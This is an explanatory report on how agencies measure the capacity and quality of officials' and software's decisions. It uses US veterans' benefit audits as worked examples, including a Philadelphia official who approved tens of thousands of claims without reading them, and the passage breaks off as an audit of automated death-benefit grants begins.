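# Performance evaluation of automated decision systems in public administration

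## How officials' decisions are checked and what changes when software decides

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or firm, or supplies part of one. Governments use these systems to grant benefits, set levels of care, flag suspected fraud and choose tax returns for audit. Evaluating their performance means measuring how much official work they do and how well they do it. Officials did this work before, and agencies have long had ways of checking them. Several of those checks can also be used on software, but they don't always measure the same thing when software replaces a person.

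In end-to-end automation, software takes a case from application to decision letter with no official involved, so checking the software's result also checks the agency's decision. In decision support, software gathers information, summarises it or recommends a decision, and an official signs the decision. A good recommendation doesn't help an applicant if the official ignores it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers mostly test such tools for predictive accuracy, when they should test whether the tools improve decisions and people's lives. They cite a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that suggested employment programmes for jobseekers and largely ignored it.

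Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, describe a common hybrid of these arrangements as a default, in which the software's result stands unless an official steps in. An override occurs when an official replaces the software's result. A very low override rate is hard to interpret because it could come from excellent software or from officials who click "accept" without looking.

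The type of software also affects what an evaluator can do. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five classes. People write the rules of hand-coded systems, while glass-box and black-box systems learn theirs from data. People can read the rules of a glass-box system but not those of a black-box system. General-purpose systems include large language models, and agentic systems carry out tasks in several steps. An auditor can read a hand-coded rule line by line and expect the same inputs to give the same answer. An auditor can do neither with a language model, and its supplier may change it between audits.

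### Capacity, quality and two kinds of error

Capacity is how many cases an agency decides, how fast, at what cost and with what backlog. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' challenges to benefit decisions, issued 103,245 decisions in fiscal year 2023 and ended the year with 208,155 appeals waiting, about two years' work. These figures come from *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

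Quality refers to whether decisions are correct, lawful, properly explained and consistent between like cases. It can change independently of capacity, or appear to. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a rise of 62%, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, rejects that accuracy rate.

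An outcome error is a wrong result, such as an incorrect grant, denial or amount. A procedural error is a breach of the rules on evidence, reasons or notice, whether or not the result was right. An official who has to weigh five factors can misapply two of them and still reach the correct answer. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, uses that example to argue that reviewers should look at reasoning as well as results, since the same mistake may produce a wrong answer in the next case. An evaluation that compares only results would score this decision the same as a properly reasoned one.

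### How agencies check officials

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1970s that fair hearings alone would not make agencies accurate and that agencies also needed a quality assurance system. He called this the "management side of due process". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, revived the phrase while complaining that many government processes still lack even rudimentary error checks. Agencies that do check their decisions use some mix of output targets, sampled cases, repeat decisions, appeal results and review by colleagues.

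An output target sets the number of cases an official should finish in a given period, and it measures only capacity. About 1,500 administrative law judges at the US Social Security Administration disposed of more than 750,000 cases in 2018, or some 500 each, and one judge told GAO, "If productivity increases, quality decreases." In 2013, the agency had capped its judges at 960 decisions a year as part of an effort to improve quality. Ho and colleagues don't treat the trade-off as inevitable, since agencies have sometimes raised output while keeping or improving quality. But a target can't show whether higher output has lowered quality, and it rewards officials who take the short files first.

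In work sampling, an agency draws a sample of finished cases, and reviewers check each one against a checklist or legal standard. This gives an estimate of the rate of visible errors in the whole caseload, with far less work than reading every case. In industrial engineering, the term has an older meaning, which is observing workers at random moments to record how they spend their time.

The results of a review depend heavily on how the agency chooses the cases. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), also from the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory body, describes the options. Simple random sampling gives a fair picture of the caseload but uses reviewers' time on cases that are unlikely to cause concern. Stratified sampling takes extra cases of chosen types, such as a category of claim with a history of mistakes, but can systematically miss problems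 elsewhere. Targeted selection picks cases with known features, so it suits known problems. Whichever method the agency uses, reviewers mostly work from the file, which may look complete even if the official never requested a hospital record. Routine checks also failed to catch the faulty work of an official in Philadelphia who authorised 85,300 veterans' claims.

In a re-decision audit, independent reviewers decide sampled cases again, rather than only checking the files for defects, and compare their results with the original decisions. Ideally, they don't know what the first official decided. This is the most direct way to measure outcome errors, but the results are harder to interpret where the law leaves room for judgement. In one Social Security hearing office, one judge granted 89% of claims and another, who faced the same population of claimants, granted 19%. The two can't both be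 applying the same standard, but a reviewer's disagreement with either judge doesn't necessarily prove an error. Auditors therefore need to measure how often reviewers agree with each other, so they can tell how much of the disagreement with the original official goes beyond ordinary differences between reviewers. The audit will also miss mistakes when reviewers share the official's misreading of a rule.

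The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that are changed or sent back. It takes little extra work to collect, because appeals happen anyway, and officials care about it. But it is a poor estimate of quality across all decisions, since claimants choose which cases to appeal. People without a lawyer or money often don't appeal even when they have a good case. Someone who wrongly received a benefit has no reason to appeal, and in many programmes nobody else is allowed to.

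If an agency issues 10,000 denials, of which 500 are appealed and 400 reversed, its reversal rate is 80%. Appeal bodies have found fault with 4% of all denials, but the rate gives no information about the 9,500 that no one challenged. Appeals can also take years, by which time the official has forgotten the case. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that the reasons for returned cases hardly changed over time, and that returning them had not much altered its judges' behaviour.

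In supervisory review, a senior colleague or quality team checks an official's work before or after it takes effect. Checking it beforehand can prevent harm, and the official still remembers the case. A reviewer from the same office knows the work but may be reluctant to criticise a colleague, while an outsider is freer to criticise but less likely to understand the pressures of the job. Review measures how well the work meets the reviewer's standard, so its value depends on that standard staying strict. Review is also easy to cut. For example, an appeals office in the US immigration service reduced its supervision of some officers' drafts as caseloads rose.

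For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5 to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by a team of full-time attorneys, who wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Random selection made the programme a natural experiment, which provides unusually good evidence on whether this kind of review improves decisions. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

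The researchers' explanation is that the team had two conflicting jobs, correcting errors and producing the Board's accuracy figure. A lenient standard kept the figure between 91% and 95%. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. Appealed cases are a selected group, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the approved decisions were faulty. The randomised comparison doesn't have this selection problem, and its result is more damaging.

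### What a sample can establish

Suppose reviewers draw n cases at random and find errors in x of them. The estimated error rate is p = x/n. Another draw would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In fiscal year 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under its newer appeals procedure, a rate of 8.1% with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points. The Board issued 23,529 decisions of this type that year, so the formula gives roughly 1,600 to 2,200 faulty ones. Curda reported GAO's range as 1,620 to 2,220. Judges may have corrected some of these errors before the letters went out, but the Board didn't track whether they acted on the reviewers' memos.

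The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The Board wants its monthly figure to be accurate to within 5 points and assumes 90% accuracy. For these values the formula gives 138 cases, and the Board draws about 137 a month for its older procedure. An agency can manage a sample of that size, but it is much harder to review enough cases for one official. If a supervisor reads five of an official's cases a month and finds errors in 6 of the year's 60, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take 7.6 points, a range that runs from excellent to alarming. A sample that measures an institution's accuracy quite well therefore usually includes too few cases from each official to rank them.

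The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling, not how reviewers define an error. The Board's reviewers counted only mistakes they considered "undebatable", out of respect for judges' discretion. Over the same few years, the court that hears appeals from the Board sent back about 80% of the cases that reached it. Part of the gap between that figure and the Board's own error rate comes from which cases veterans appeal, and part from the Board's narrower definition, so a larger sample would not close it.

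The formula also fails when reviewers find no errors, because x = 0 gives a margin of zero. Reviewers can instead calculate the highest true error rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of a clean sample. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n cases are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

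If a test of 100 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. For a system that decides 50,000 cases a month, that would mean up to 1,500 wrong decisions a month, though the real number could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. An evaluator who finds no errors in 100 cases at each of ten stages of a process, then adds the ten 3% limits, will get a greatly exaggerated 30%.

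### Why software's errors behave differently

An official's mistakes vary with fatigue, skill and the case at hand, so a tired caseworker may misread one payslip and get the next right. Software repeats a mistake in every similar case. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six consecutive months, which may exclude women who were on maternity leave. A program that applied this rule exactly as written would treat every such woman the same way until someone changed the rule. These errors are correlated because they share a cause, so one wrong decision is a sign that there are others.

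If a fault of this kind occurs in 0.5% of 50,000 monthly cases, it affects 250 people a month. A random sample of 100 cases has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. If reviewers draw a new sample of 100 each month, the chance that they have missed the fault falls to 5% after six months, but by then it has affected 1,500 people. A single sample needs about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Even then, reviewers may see only one or two examples, which look like isolated mistakes unless someone asks what caused them.

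The sampling formula holds even when errors are correlated, as long as reviewers draw cases at random from the whole caseload, because the proportion of cases with errors does not depend on whether those errors are scattered or bunched. Correlation matters when reviewers take cases in batches, for example by picking a few claim types and reading 20 cases of each. The variance of the estimated error rate then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors within a batch. If the cases in a batch are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1, and 100 cases in five batches carry only as much information as five cases.

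Correlated errors are harder to detect but easier to correct. Once the agency understands the fault, one change to the rule corrects every later case, and a search of the records can find everyone already affected, though they still need new decisions. An evaluator can also write test cases for each rule instead of sampling at random, including rare combinations that a random sample would almost never contain. For software, a hundred well-chosen test cases may reveal more about faults than a hundred random ones, although only the random ones give an error rate.

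Appraising officials differs from evaluating software because it can change how the person behaves. Social Security judges have an online tool that shows them which of their decisions were sent back and suggests training on the issues involved. The Board's experience is a reason not to assume that such feedback works. Any improvement is also limited to the individual, so the agency has to repeat the effort for each judge. Differences among officials give applicants some protection, since those who go to other officials escape one official's misunderstanding of a rule. That protection disappears when the policy itself is ambiguous and a whole group of officials misreads it in the same way. Officials can therefore make correlated errors too, though such errors are the normal case for software.

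### The case for testing software, and what accuracy leaves out

Coglianese and Lai start from the weaknesses of officials: limited memory, fatigue, a tendency to favour information that confirms what they already believe, and racial and gender bias. Groups add other problems, such as the suppression of dissent. Their longer article, *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), describes human judgement as itself a kind of algorithm, and a far from transparent one. The right test for software is therefore whether it does better than the officials it would replace, not whether it is perfect, since the existing system isn't perfect either.

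There is a strong argument that software can be evaluated more rigorously than staff, because many of the checks recommended for software have no real equivalent for officials. An agency can run the program alongside officials for a trial period, publish the validation data, bring in outside auditors, and repeat the tests for every new version. It can do much of this before the software affects any applicant. It can also have the program decide 10,000 old cases overnight, or decide the same case again with one fact changed, which an official could not do without remembering the first attempt. To use machine learning, the agency must also state its goal in mathematical terms, which gives evaluators something definite to measure against. If the tests reveal a bias, one shared program may be easier to fix than many officials are to retrain.

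Some of the evidence that software performs better than officials is less secure for benefit decisions than it looks. Research suggests that algorithms could cut jailing rates before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and could help inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. These figures are projections, but in both settings a later event gives some indication of whether a prediction was right, such as a defendant committing a crime or an inspector finding a violation. No such event shows whether someone was entitled to a disability benefit. Software for benefit decisions is therefore usually judged against officials' past decisions, and software that matches those decisions perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. This is a reason to use prospective benchmarking, which reserves a random set of new cases for officials to decide.

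The larger objection is that administrative law requires more than accuracy. Under the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, US courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error, and the cost to the government. Coglianese and Lai think automated decisions would pass this test quite easily if they reduced errors and were more efficient. In their report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Ho and colleagues read the test as requiring accuracy across the whole system, which would make good error statistics legally useful.

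People also have a claim to reasons, to notice, and to rules made by somebody with authority. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review the changes. Software can then score 100% against its specification while applying a rule that no legislature passed. Testing won't catch this if the test cases come from the same specification. As a remedy, Citron proposed a form of quality control in which the agency investigates its own systems without waiting for claimants to challenge them.

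Coglianese and Lai reply that officials are black boxes too and need not explain themselves completely. They think an agency could probably satisfy the courts by describing in general terms how its algorithm works and what data it uses. Rulings by the veterans' court suggest that this is optimistic, at least for benefits. About three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for sending back Board decisions were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings. These were human decisions, and the Board pointed out that the court rarely reversed the result, but the veteran still had to wait for a new decision. A general description of an algorithm would do little to tell a veteran why the agency discounted a particular doctor's letter.

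An official who signs a bad decision can be asked about it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that hand-coded systems move discretion from individual officials into software and make accountability more diffuse, which became a central problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where many people shared responsibility. Even a precise error rate may not establish who has to act on it.

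## One official who authorised 85,300 veterans' claims

In July 2024, a confidential complaint accused a claims official at the Philadelphia office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs of "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day, with a manager's permission. The department's independent watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (OIG), investigated and confirmed the complaint in *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025). The official's job was to sign off work that somebody else had prepared. Decision-support software leaves people the same job, although no software made the decisions in this case.

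Staff gather the evidence for a disability claim, a rating specialist decides what the veteran is entitled to, and a claims processor drafts the award and the letter. A senior official then authorises the decision, which releases the money. The official must first check that the right person signed the application, that the decision covers every condition the veteran claimed, that the dates are correct and that the department's databases are up to date. This usually means opening several documents. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the branch that decides claims before any appeal, regards the senior official as the last check against mistakes.

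### The output and the warnings

Over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the Philadelphia official authorised about 85,300 claims, about 19 times the national average for the post. The official took 4.7 minutes over each, while other senior officials took about 21. VA OIG gives these figures for each year:

| Fiscal year | Official's authorisations | Average for other senior officials | Official's minutes per claim | Others' minutes per claim |
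|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,448 | 1,222 | 6.3 | 21.7 |
| 2023 | 39,638 | 1,509 | 3.6 | 20.9 |
| 2024 | 28,225 | 1,801 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| All three | 85,311 | 4,532 | 4.7 | 21.1 |

The time recorded for each claim appears to run from the official's first action on it to its authorisation. At 3.6 minutes each, the 2023 claims add up to about 2,380 hours, more than the 2,080 hours in a year of 40-hour weeks. The official must have worked long hours or kept several claims open at once. If the claims overlapped, each got less than 3.6 minutes of attention. At the pace of other senior officials, the same claims would have required between six and seven people.

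The most direct evidence of how the official worked is the log in the department's electronic file system, which records the documents each user opens. From January to June 2024, the official authorised about 15,600 decisions and opened about 17,700 documents. Some 91% of these were rating narratives, in which the rating staff explain the decision that the official had to check. The rest included 28 claim applications, six military separation papers and four power-of-attorney forms. For about 300 decisions, the official opened no documents.

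Managers had long known how many claims the official was authorising. When the district office that oversees Philadelphia asked about the numbers in July 2023, the official's supervisor told a colleague, "I can explain away". That October, the district director wrote to the head of the Philadelphia office that it was "not physically possible to do that many authorizations" and still do the job. Another district director recalled an old motto, "Y and fly", for authorising awards without reviewing them.

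The head of the office replied that the official mostly handled simple claims, with one to three conditions each, and that a supervisor screened them beforehand. The evidence for both explanations is weak. Only about 55% of the claims the official authorised in early 2024 had three or fewer conditions. The supervisor told investigators that not every claim was screened, and that colleagues received screened claims too. Those colleagues often checked the claims again, because a mistake would count against them in their quality reviews.

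The district director then sent her a list of six claims that the official had authorised between 8:12 and 9:30 one morning, some within seconds of each other. She answered that the official read claims two at a time, authorised both and spent the next 30 minutes on another pair. VA OIG rechecked the data and found that the official had processed 27 claims in those 78 minutes.

From about October 2023, the manager of the claims centre limited the official to eight to ten authorisations an hour, roughly half the earlier pace. This left six to eight minutes a claim but did not require the official to open the file. The official didn't always keep to the limit. Even at ten an hour, the 28,225 authorisations of fiscal year 2024 would have taken more than 2,800 hours.

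National leaders heard of the case in June 2024 and ordered an analysis, which confirmed that the official was a national outlier. A project team followed at the end of the year. The district director who organised it said its aim was to find good practices in Philadelphia that other offices could copy. The team found none and warned of a "potential risk to the Agency". Neither the analysts nor the project team made recommendations or examined which documents the official had opened.

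### Three cases a month and an audit of 32

The official met the quality standard every year. VBA appraises its claims processors through individual quality reviews, a form of work sampling. Each month, a quality specialist in the regional office picks three of a senior official's cases at random and marks them against a checklist. The department's published accuracy figure comes from a separate national sample. The Philadelphia official's quality rating was about 96.9% in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, but the reviews covered less than 1% of the official's work. Three reviews a month would have covered about 0.1% of the official's 2023 authorisations, compared with 2.4% for an average senior official.

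VA OIG ran a re-decision audit of the authorising step, using a simple random sample of 32 from the 15,599 decisions that the official had authorised from January to June 2024, when the hourly limit was supposedly in force. The team reviewed each file to check whether the official had been right to authorise the decision, and found at least one error in 27 of them. The official had opened only the rating narrative in 31 of the 32 cases, and nothing in the other. The investigators knew whose work they were judging and what the complaint alleged, which might have made them stricter, but VBA's own policy staff reviewed the results and agreed with them.

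The estimated error rate is 27/32, or 84%, which gives about 13,200 faulty decisions out of 15,600. VA OIG reports a margin of error at 90% confidence, for which the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96:

1.645 × √(0.844 × 0.156/32) ≈ 0.106

The margin is about 11 points, which gives a range of 73% to 95%, or roughly 11,400 to 14,900 decisions. At the more usual 95% confidence, the margin is about 12.6 points. The formula is only approximate for a sample this small, and Wilson's method, which is more accurate in such cases, gives a 95% range of 68% to 93%. By any of these calculations, most of the decisions had something wrong with them.

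VA OIG sorted the errors into three classes. A monetary impact error led to a wrong payment. In one case, VBA processed an application signed by a private attorney who had no authority to represent the veteran, and overpaid the veteran by about $14,300. A potential impact error could affect a veteran's benefits but had not yet produced a wrong payment. In one case, nobody had decided the sleep apnoea part of a veteran's claim. A procedural deficiency broke the department's rules without directly affecting benefits. For example, a claim that the veteran wanted handled under a faster procedure had the wrong label in the database. Over half of the sampled decisions had at least one procedural deficiency, and a single decision could have errors of more than one class.

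The headline 84% therefore combines payment errors with mislabelled records. Only four of the 32 decisions, or 12.5%, had payment errors, with a plausible range of about 5% to 28%. The total of overpayments and underpayments is even less certain. The best estimate was $11.8 million, with a margin of $9.6 million, so VA OIG reported the lower limit of $2.2 million. VBA still objected that the draft made this figure sound confirmed, and VA OIG changed the wording.

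The larger gap in the audit is that it had no comparison group. VA OIG did not draw a matching sample from senior officials who took 21 minutes a claim, so nobody knows how many errors they let through. VBA also pointed out that senior officials aren't trained to evaluate disabilities and can't verify every part of a decision. Other people made many of the errors, and the official failed to catch them. Inspectors have also found high error rates elsewhere in the department. *Statement of Stephen Bracci* (Bracci, 2024), testimony to Congress by a director in the inspector general's office, reports wrong payments in an estimated 38% of hip and knee replacement claims. Those claims aren't typical and their rules had recently changed, but the figure is three times the Philadelphia payment error rate. The audit leaves little doubt that the official's work was bad, but it can't show how much worse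 it was than careful work.

VBA accepted both of VA OIG's recommendations. It received a list of 29 faulty claims to correct by the end of 2025, and planned to evaluate its controls on unusually fast officials by the end of January 2026. VA OIG recommended correcting only the errors in the cases it had reviewed, and did not recommend that VBA search for the other 13,000 or so faulty decisions from those six months, or for any from the rest of the three years.

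### Why the two reviews disagreed

The project team blamed the sample size, arguing that three cases a month suited an official with 2,000 to 3,000 transactions since 2022, but not this one, who had over 70,000. VBA's deputy under secretary for field operations likewise suggested a sliding scale, with more reviews for people who handle more claims. Checking these people more often makes sense because the same error rate harms more veterans, but the sample size doesn't explain the 96.9% rating.

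The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases reviewed. The size of the caseload, N, affects the exact margin of error only through the factor √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where n is the number of cases sampled. This factor is about 0.99 for 36 cases out of 1,500 and almost exactly 1 for 36 out of 39,638. The routine reviews were therefore about as precise for the Philadelphia official as for anyone else. At three cases a month, they covered 36 cases a year, more than the 32 that VA OIG needed to expose the problem.

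If 84% of decisions had errors, the chance that three random cases in a single month were all error-free is 0.16³, or about 0.4%. Even at 73%, the bottom of VA OIG's range, it is only 2%. Over a year, at the 84% rate, the routine reviewers should have found errors in about 30 of 36 cases, whereas a rating of 96.9% corresponds to about one. Chance can't explain this difference, so either the two sets of reviewers counted different things or the routine reviewers missed errors.

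Part of the difference could come from what the percentage measures. Tasks 6 to 11 on the checklist generally apply to senior officials. If the rating is the share of tasks done correctly, a file with one error in six tasks scores 83%, not zero. But if 84% of files had one failed task each, the rating would still be about 86%. Files with several errors, or with tasks that didn't apply, would lower it.

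The checklist, which VA OIG reprints in full, covers much of what the audit found. Task 6 covers whether the decision dealt with every issue, so the forgotten sleep apnoea claim belongs there. Task 11 covers whether staff updated every system correctly, and its list of errors includes wrong labels like those VA OIG found. The checklist has no line for an application signed by someone without authority, although a reviewer could perhaps have recorded that under a more general heading, such as an invalid change in payment. That omission made one of the costlier mistakes in the audit also one of the easiest for a reviewer using the checklist to miss.

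Task 12 matters more. It collects "correctable comments", defects that need fixing but that the reviewer doesn't consider critical. It lists wrong or missing labels again, for cases where the reviewer doesn't consider them critical under task 11. One reviewer can therefore record an error where another leaves a comment on the same mistake in the same file. If comments don't lower the rating, as the wording suggests, a lenient reviewer could have passed many of the files that VA OIG counted as faulty. Procedural deficiencies were the most common class in the audit, so this would explain a good part of the disagreement.

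There is also evidence that the routine reviewers missed errors. In 2020 the inspector general's office examined the quality teams in VBA's regional offices. Bracci told Congress that the inspector general's staff estimated that the teams' specialists had missed errors in about 35% of their reviews, and found that the specialists' checks on each other's work were too weak to catch this. When a claims processor contested an error, regional managers wrongly overturned the specialist's finding about half the time. VBA had satisfied the inspector general's recommendations by the time of the testimony, so reviewers in 2024 may have caught more errors.

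These rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose reviewers missed the problem in 35% of faulty files, the official contested every finding, and managers overturned half of them. An error rate of 84% would shrink to 0.84 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 27%, and the official would still have failed badly. If the reviewers had counted only payment errors, the same steps would reduce a 12.5% error rate to about 4%, for a rating of 96%, which is close to what the official received. This is not proof, because the calculation rests on four payment errors and on rates from several years earlier. But it suggests that missed and overturned errors don't fully explain the rating, and that the routine reviewers also used a much narrower definition of an error than VA OIG.

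The most important fact is that the official hadn't read the files, and no checklist for finished files could have shown this. Five of the 32 audited decisions were free of errors, even though the official had opened one document at most. The official had passed on somebody else's correct work. A reviewer who sees only the result will rate these decisions the same as carefully checked ones. The log of opened documents shows the difference, and it covers every decision instead of a sample. Such a log would also show whether officials who approve software recommendations have opened the documents.

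### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Philadelphia case involves one office and one extreme official. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, where review also produced flattering figures, provides much broader evidence because its judges' decisions were selected for review at random. The review programme began in 1998, and its declared goals were to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases that the veterans' court sent back. Attorneys read the selected drafts before the Board issued them, and the judge could still correct any error they reported. Ho and colleagues compared the later outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed decisions from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had previously run the Board's quality review office.

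Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals in data from 2003 to 2016. At least 30,000 drafts would have gone through review, so a useful effect would have been hard to miss. If one decision in ten led to an appeal (a made-up rate, for illustration), chance alone would seldom move the reviewed group's appeal rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points. According to SIEPR, even decisions that reviewers found free of error were about as likely to be appealed as decisions they had never seen.

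The Board's own accuracy figures help explain why. Reported accuracy of 91% to 95% means that reviewers found errors in only 5% to 9% of drafts, so the review could change at most that share. Reviewers were supposed to look for errors that would lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back. But in decisions that both examined, the reviewers found inadequate reasons at one-sixth the rate that the court did, so most drafts with that defect went out to veterans unchanged. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had earlier made the opposite criticism, concluding that the Board was understating its accuracy.

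A comparison between reviewed and unreviewed drafts misses any improvement common to both. A judge who learned something from a reviewer's memo might have written better decisions from then on, whether or not anyone reviewed them, and judges might have taken more care with every draft because any of them could be picked. But if the programme had worked in this way, the court should have found less to object to over time, and years later it was still sending back about 80% of the Board decisions that reached it. Ames himself had come to suspect, while in charge, that the work wasn't helping veterans.

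### How output targets weakened the checks

In Philadelphia, the managers who received the warnings also needed the official's output. The head of a regional office is judged partly on a target for completed claims, sometimes tied to an annual bonus, and the manager of the claims centre had the same target. In fiscal year 2023 the office needed 54,420 completions to be rated "fully successful". It reached 56,122, of which 30,694 were the official's. The following year, the top rating of "outstanding" required about 66,900 completions, and the office finished with 67,151, of which 22,530 were the official's. (These totals are lower than the official's authorisations because only some types of claim count towards the target.) Colleagues would have picked up some of the work if the official had slowed down, but the office had only about 40 other senior officials, and one assistant manager wrote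 that replacing this one would take four people.

Managers' comments reflected this pressure. The claims centre manager called the arrangement part of a "years long strategy" and complained about making a fast employee slow down "for no real reason". In March 2024, the head of the office told him that the official's rate was still "mathematically and systematically impossible" and a high risk. According to VA OIG, the manager replied that necessity outweighed the risk. Investigators took "necessity" to mean the completion target. They found no evidence that the office's leaders had ever asked the official whether they were reading the files.

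Completed claims were easy to count, and everyone could see whether the office had met its target. The quality rating came from a handful of files marked by specialists, and managers in the specialists' own regional offices could overturn their findings. Bracci also reported that staff corrected about 45% of the identified errors late and never corrected about 18%. A quality check that relies on local managers to enforce it will tend to fail when they are short of completed claims.

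The Board's judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each with perhaps thousands of pages of exhibits, and one told researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board also had a reason to keep its accuracy figure high because, according to SIEPR, performance measures affected its funding. The department's general counsel questioned the figure in 2010 because the court was sending back so many cases. In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys complained to Congress that a higher quota, poor training and "gross mismanagement" had prevented accurate decisions. The Board continued to report about the same accuracy.

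Output targets can also affect reviewers. In their report for the Administrative Conference, Ho and colleagues cite evidence that quality reviewers at the Social Security Administration struggled to complete their reviews because of productivity pressure. They recommend making review a distinct job with protected time, and publishing data on the reviewed cases so that outsiders can check an agency's accuracy rate. An inspector general with access to the Philadelphia files contradicted two years of ratings using only 32 of them.

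### The cost of reading more files

Reviewers need few cases to detect an error rate of 84%, but most officials do much better than that, and telling a good one from a mediocre one takes many more cases. To estimate a 5% error rate to within two points, reviewers need about 456 cases. If each took 21 minutes, about as long as an ordinary authorisation, that would be 160 hours a year for one official. Reviewing the 42 senior officials in Philadelphia this way would take more than three full-time reviewers, whereas reviewing three cases a month from each official takes about a quarter of one person's time. Those reviewers would come from the same pool of experienced staff who decide claims. The Board's programme also showed that spending more doesn't guarantee better decisions.

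A computer can run some checks on every case, which avoids this cost. A search for decisions authorised with no document open would have found about 300 Philadelphia cases in six months. More ambitious tools examine the text of decisions. The Social Security Administration's Insight software checks a judge's draft for more than 30 kinds of problem, such as a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist, or a conclusion that a claimant can do a job that the draft's own medical findings rule out. The agency found that processing times and errors fell after it adopted the tool, although Ho and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated it rigorously. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) argues that such tools may let an agency evaluate all of its decisions continuously, where its staff could review only a small sample.

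Supervisors in Ohio's unemployment contact centre could review only a few recorded calls because listening to them took so much work. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) describes a trial in which the state's Department of Job and Family Services used generative AI to analyse about 150 calls. The department expects the tool to increase the number of calls reviewed by 50% and halve analysis time. It requires people to verify the AI's output, which limits the savings.

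Both Ohio figures are projections, which an official presented at an Amazon event about a system built on Amazon's software. They measure the capacity of the review, not its quality. To measure quality, supervisors would have to score the same calls without seeing the AI's assessment, and the department would have to compare the two. Even if they agreed on all 150 calls, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 2%, by the rule of three. The projected gain also falls far short of continuous review of every call. If supervisors had been listening to 2% of calls, a 50% increase would bring them to 3%.

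## Automated death-benefit decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly tax-free payment to a veteran's surviving spouse, child or parent. Families can qualify if the veteran died of a service-connected condition, meaning one that the department attributes to military service. The Veterans Benefits Administration uses end-to-end automation to grant some of these claims, with no employee signing off on the decision. Staff in Philadelphia decide the claims that the software has not granted. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) audited a year of the automated decisions.

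### From application to letter

When an application arrives, the software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data from them and checks the claim against rules fixed in advance. If the claim meets every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and sends the family a letter. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, it goes to the staff in Philadelphia.

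The Pension and Fiduciary Service, the part of the Veterans Benefits Administration that runs benefits for survivors, wrote the rules, and the department's technology office turned them into code. When staff handle a claim, one person gathers the evidence, another decides, and the employee who sets up the award can't also authorise it, whereas the software does all these steps itself.

The software can grant a claim but not deny one. This protects families from being refused without human review, but it also makes the reversal rate nearly useless as a check. Any rejection would have come from an official, although Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, suggests that the errors might also point to wrongful rejections. The software's more likely mistake against a family is to send a valid claim to staff, who take longer. The VA OIG audit sampled only grants,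 so it can't show how often this happens.

In May 2025 VA announced that it was automating more than 1,000 death-benefit payments or adjustments a day. The audit covered 8,488 automated grants in a year, or about 23 a day. It left out some types of grant and looked at an earlier period, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 40-fold gap. The larger figure probably consists mostly of changes to existing payments, and it doesn't measure how many new claims the software handled in place of staff.

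### Two samples of 80

The 8,488 grants dated from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors estimated that 369 of them fell outside the review's scope, which left about 8,100.

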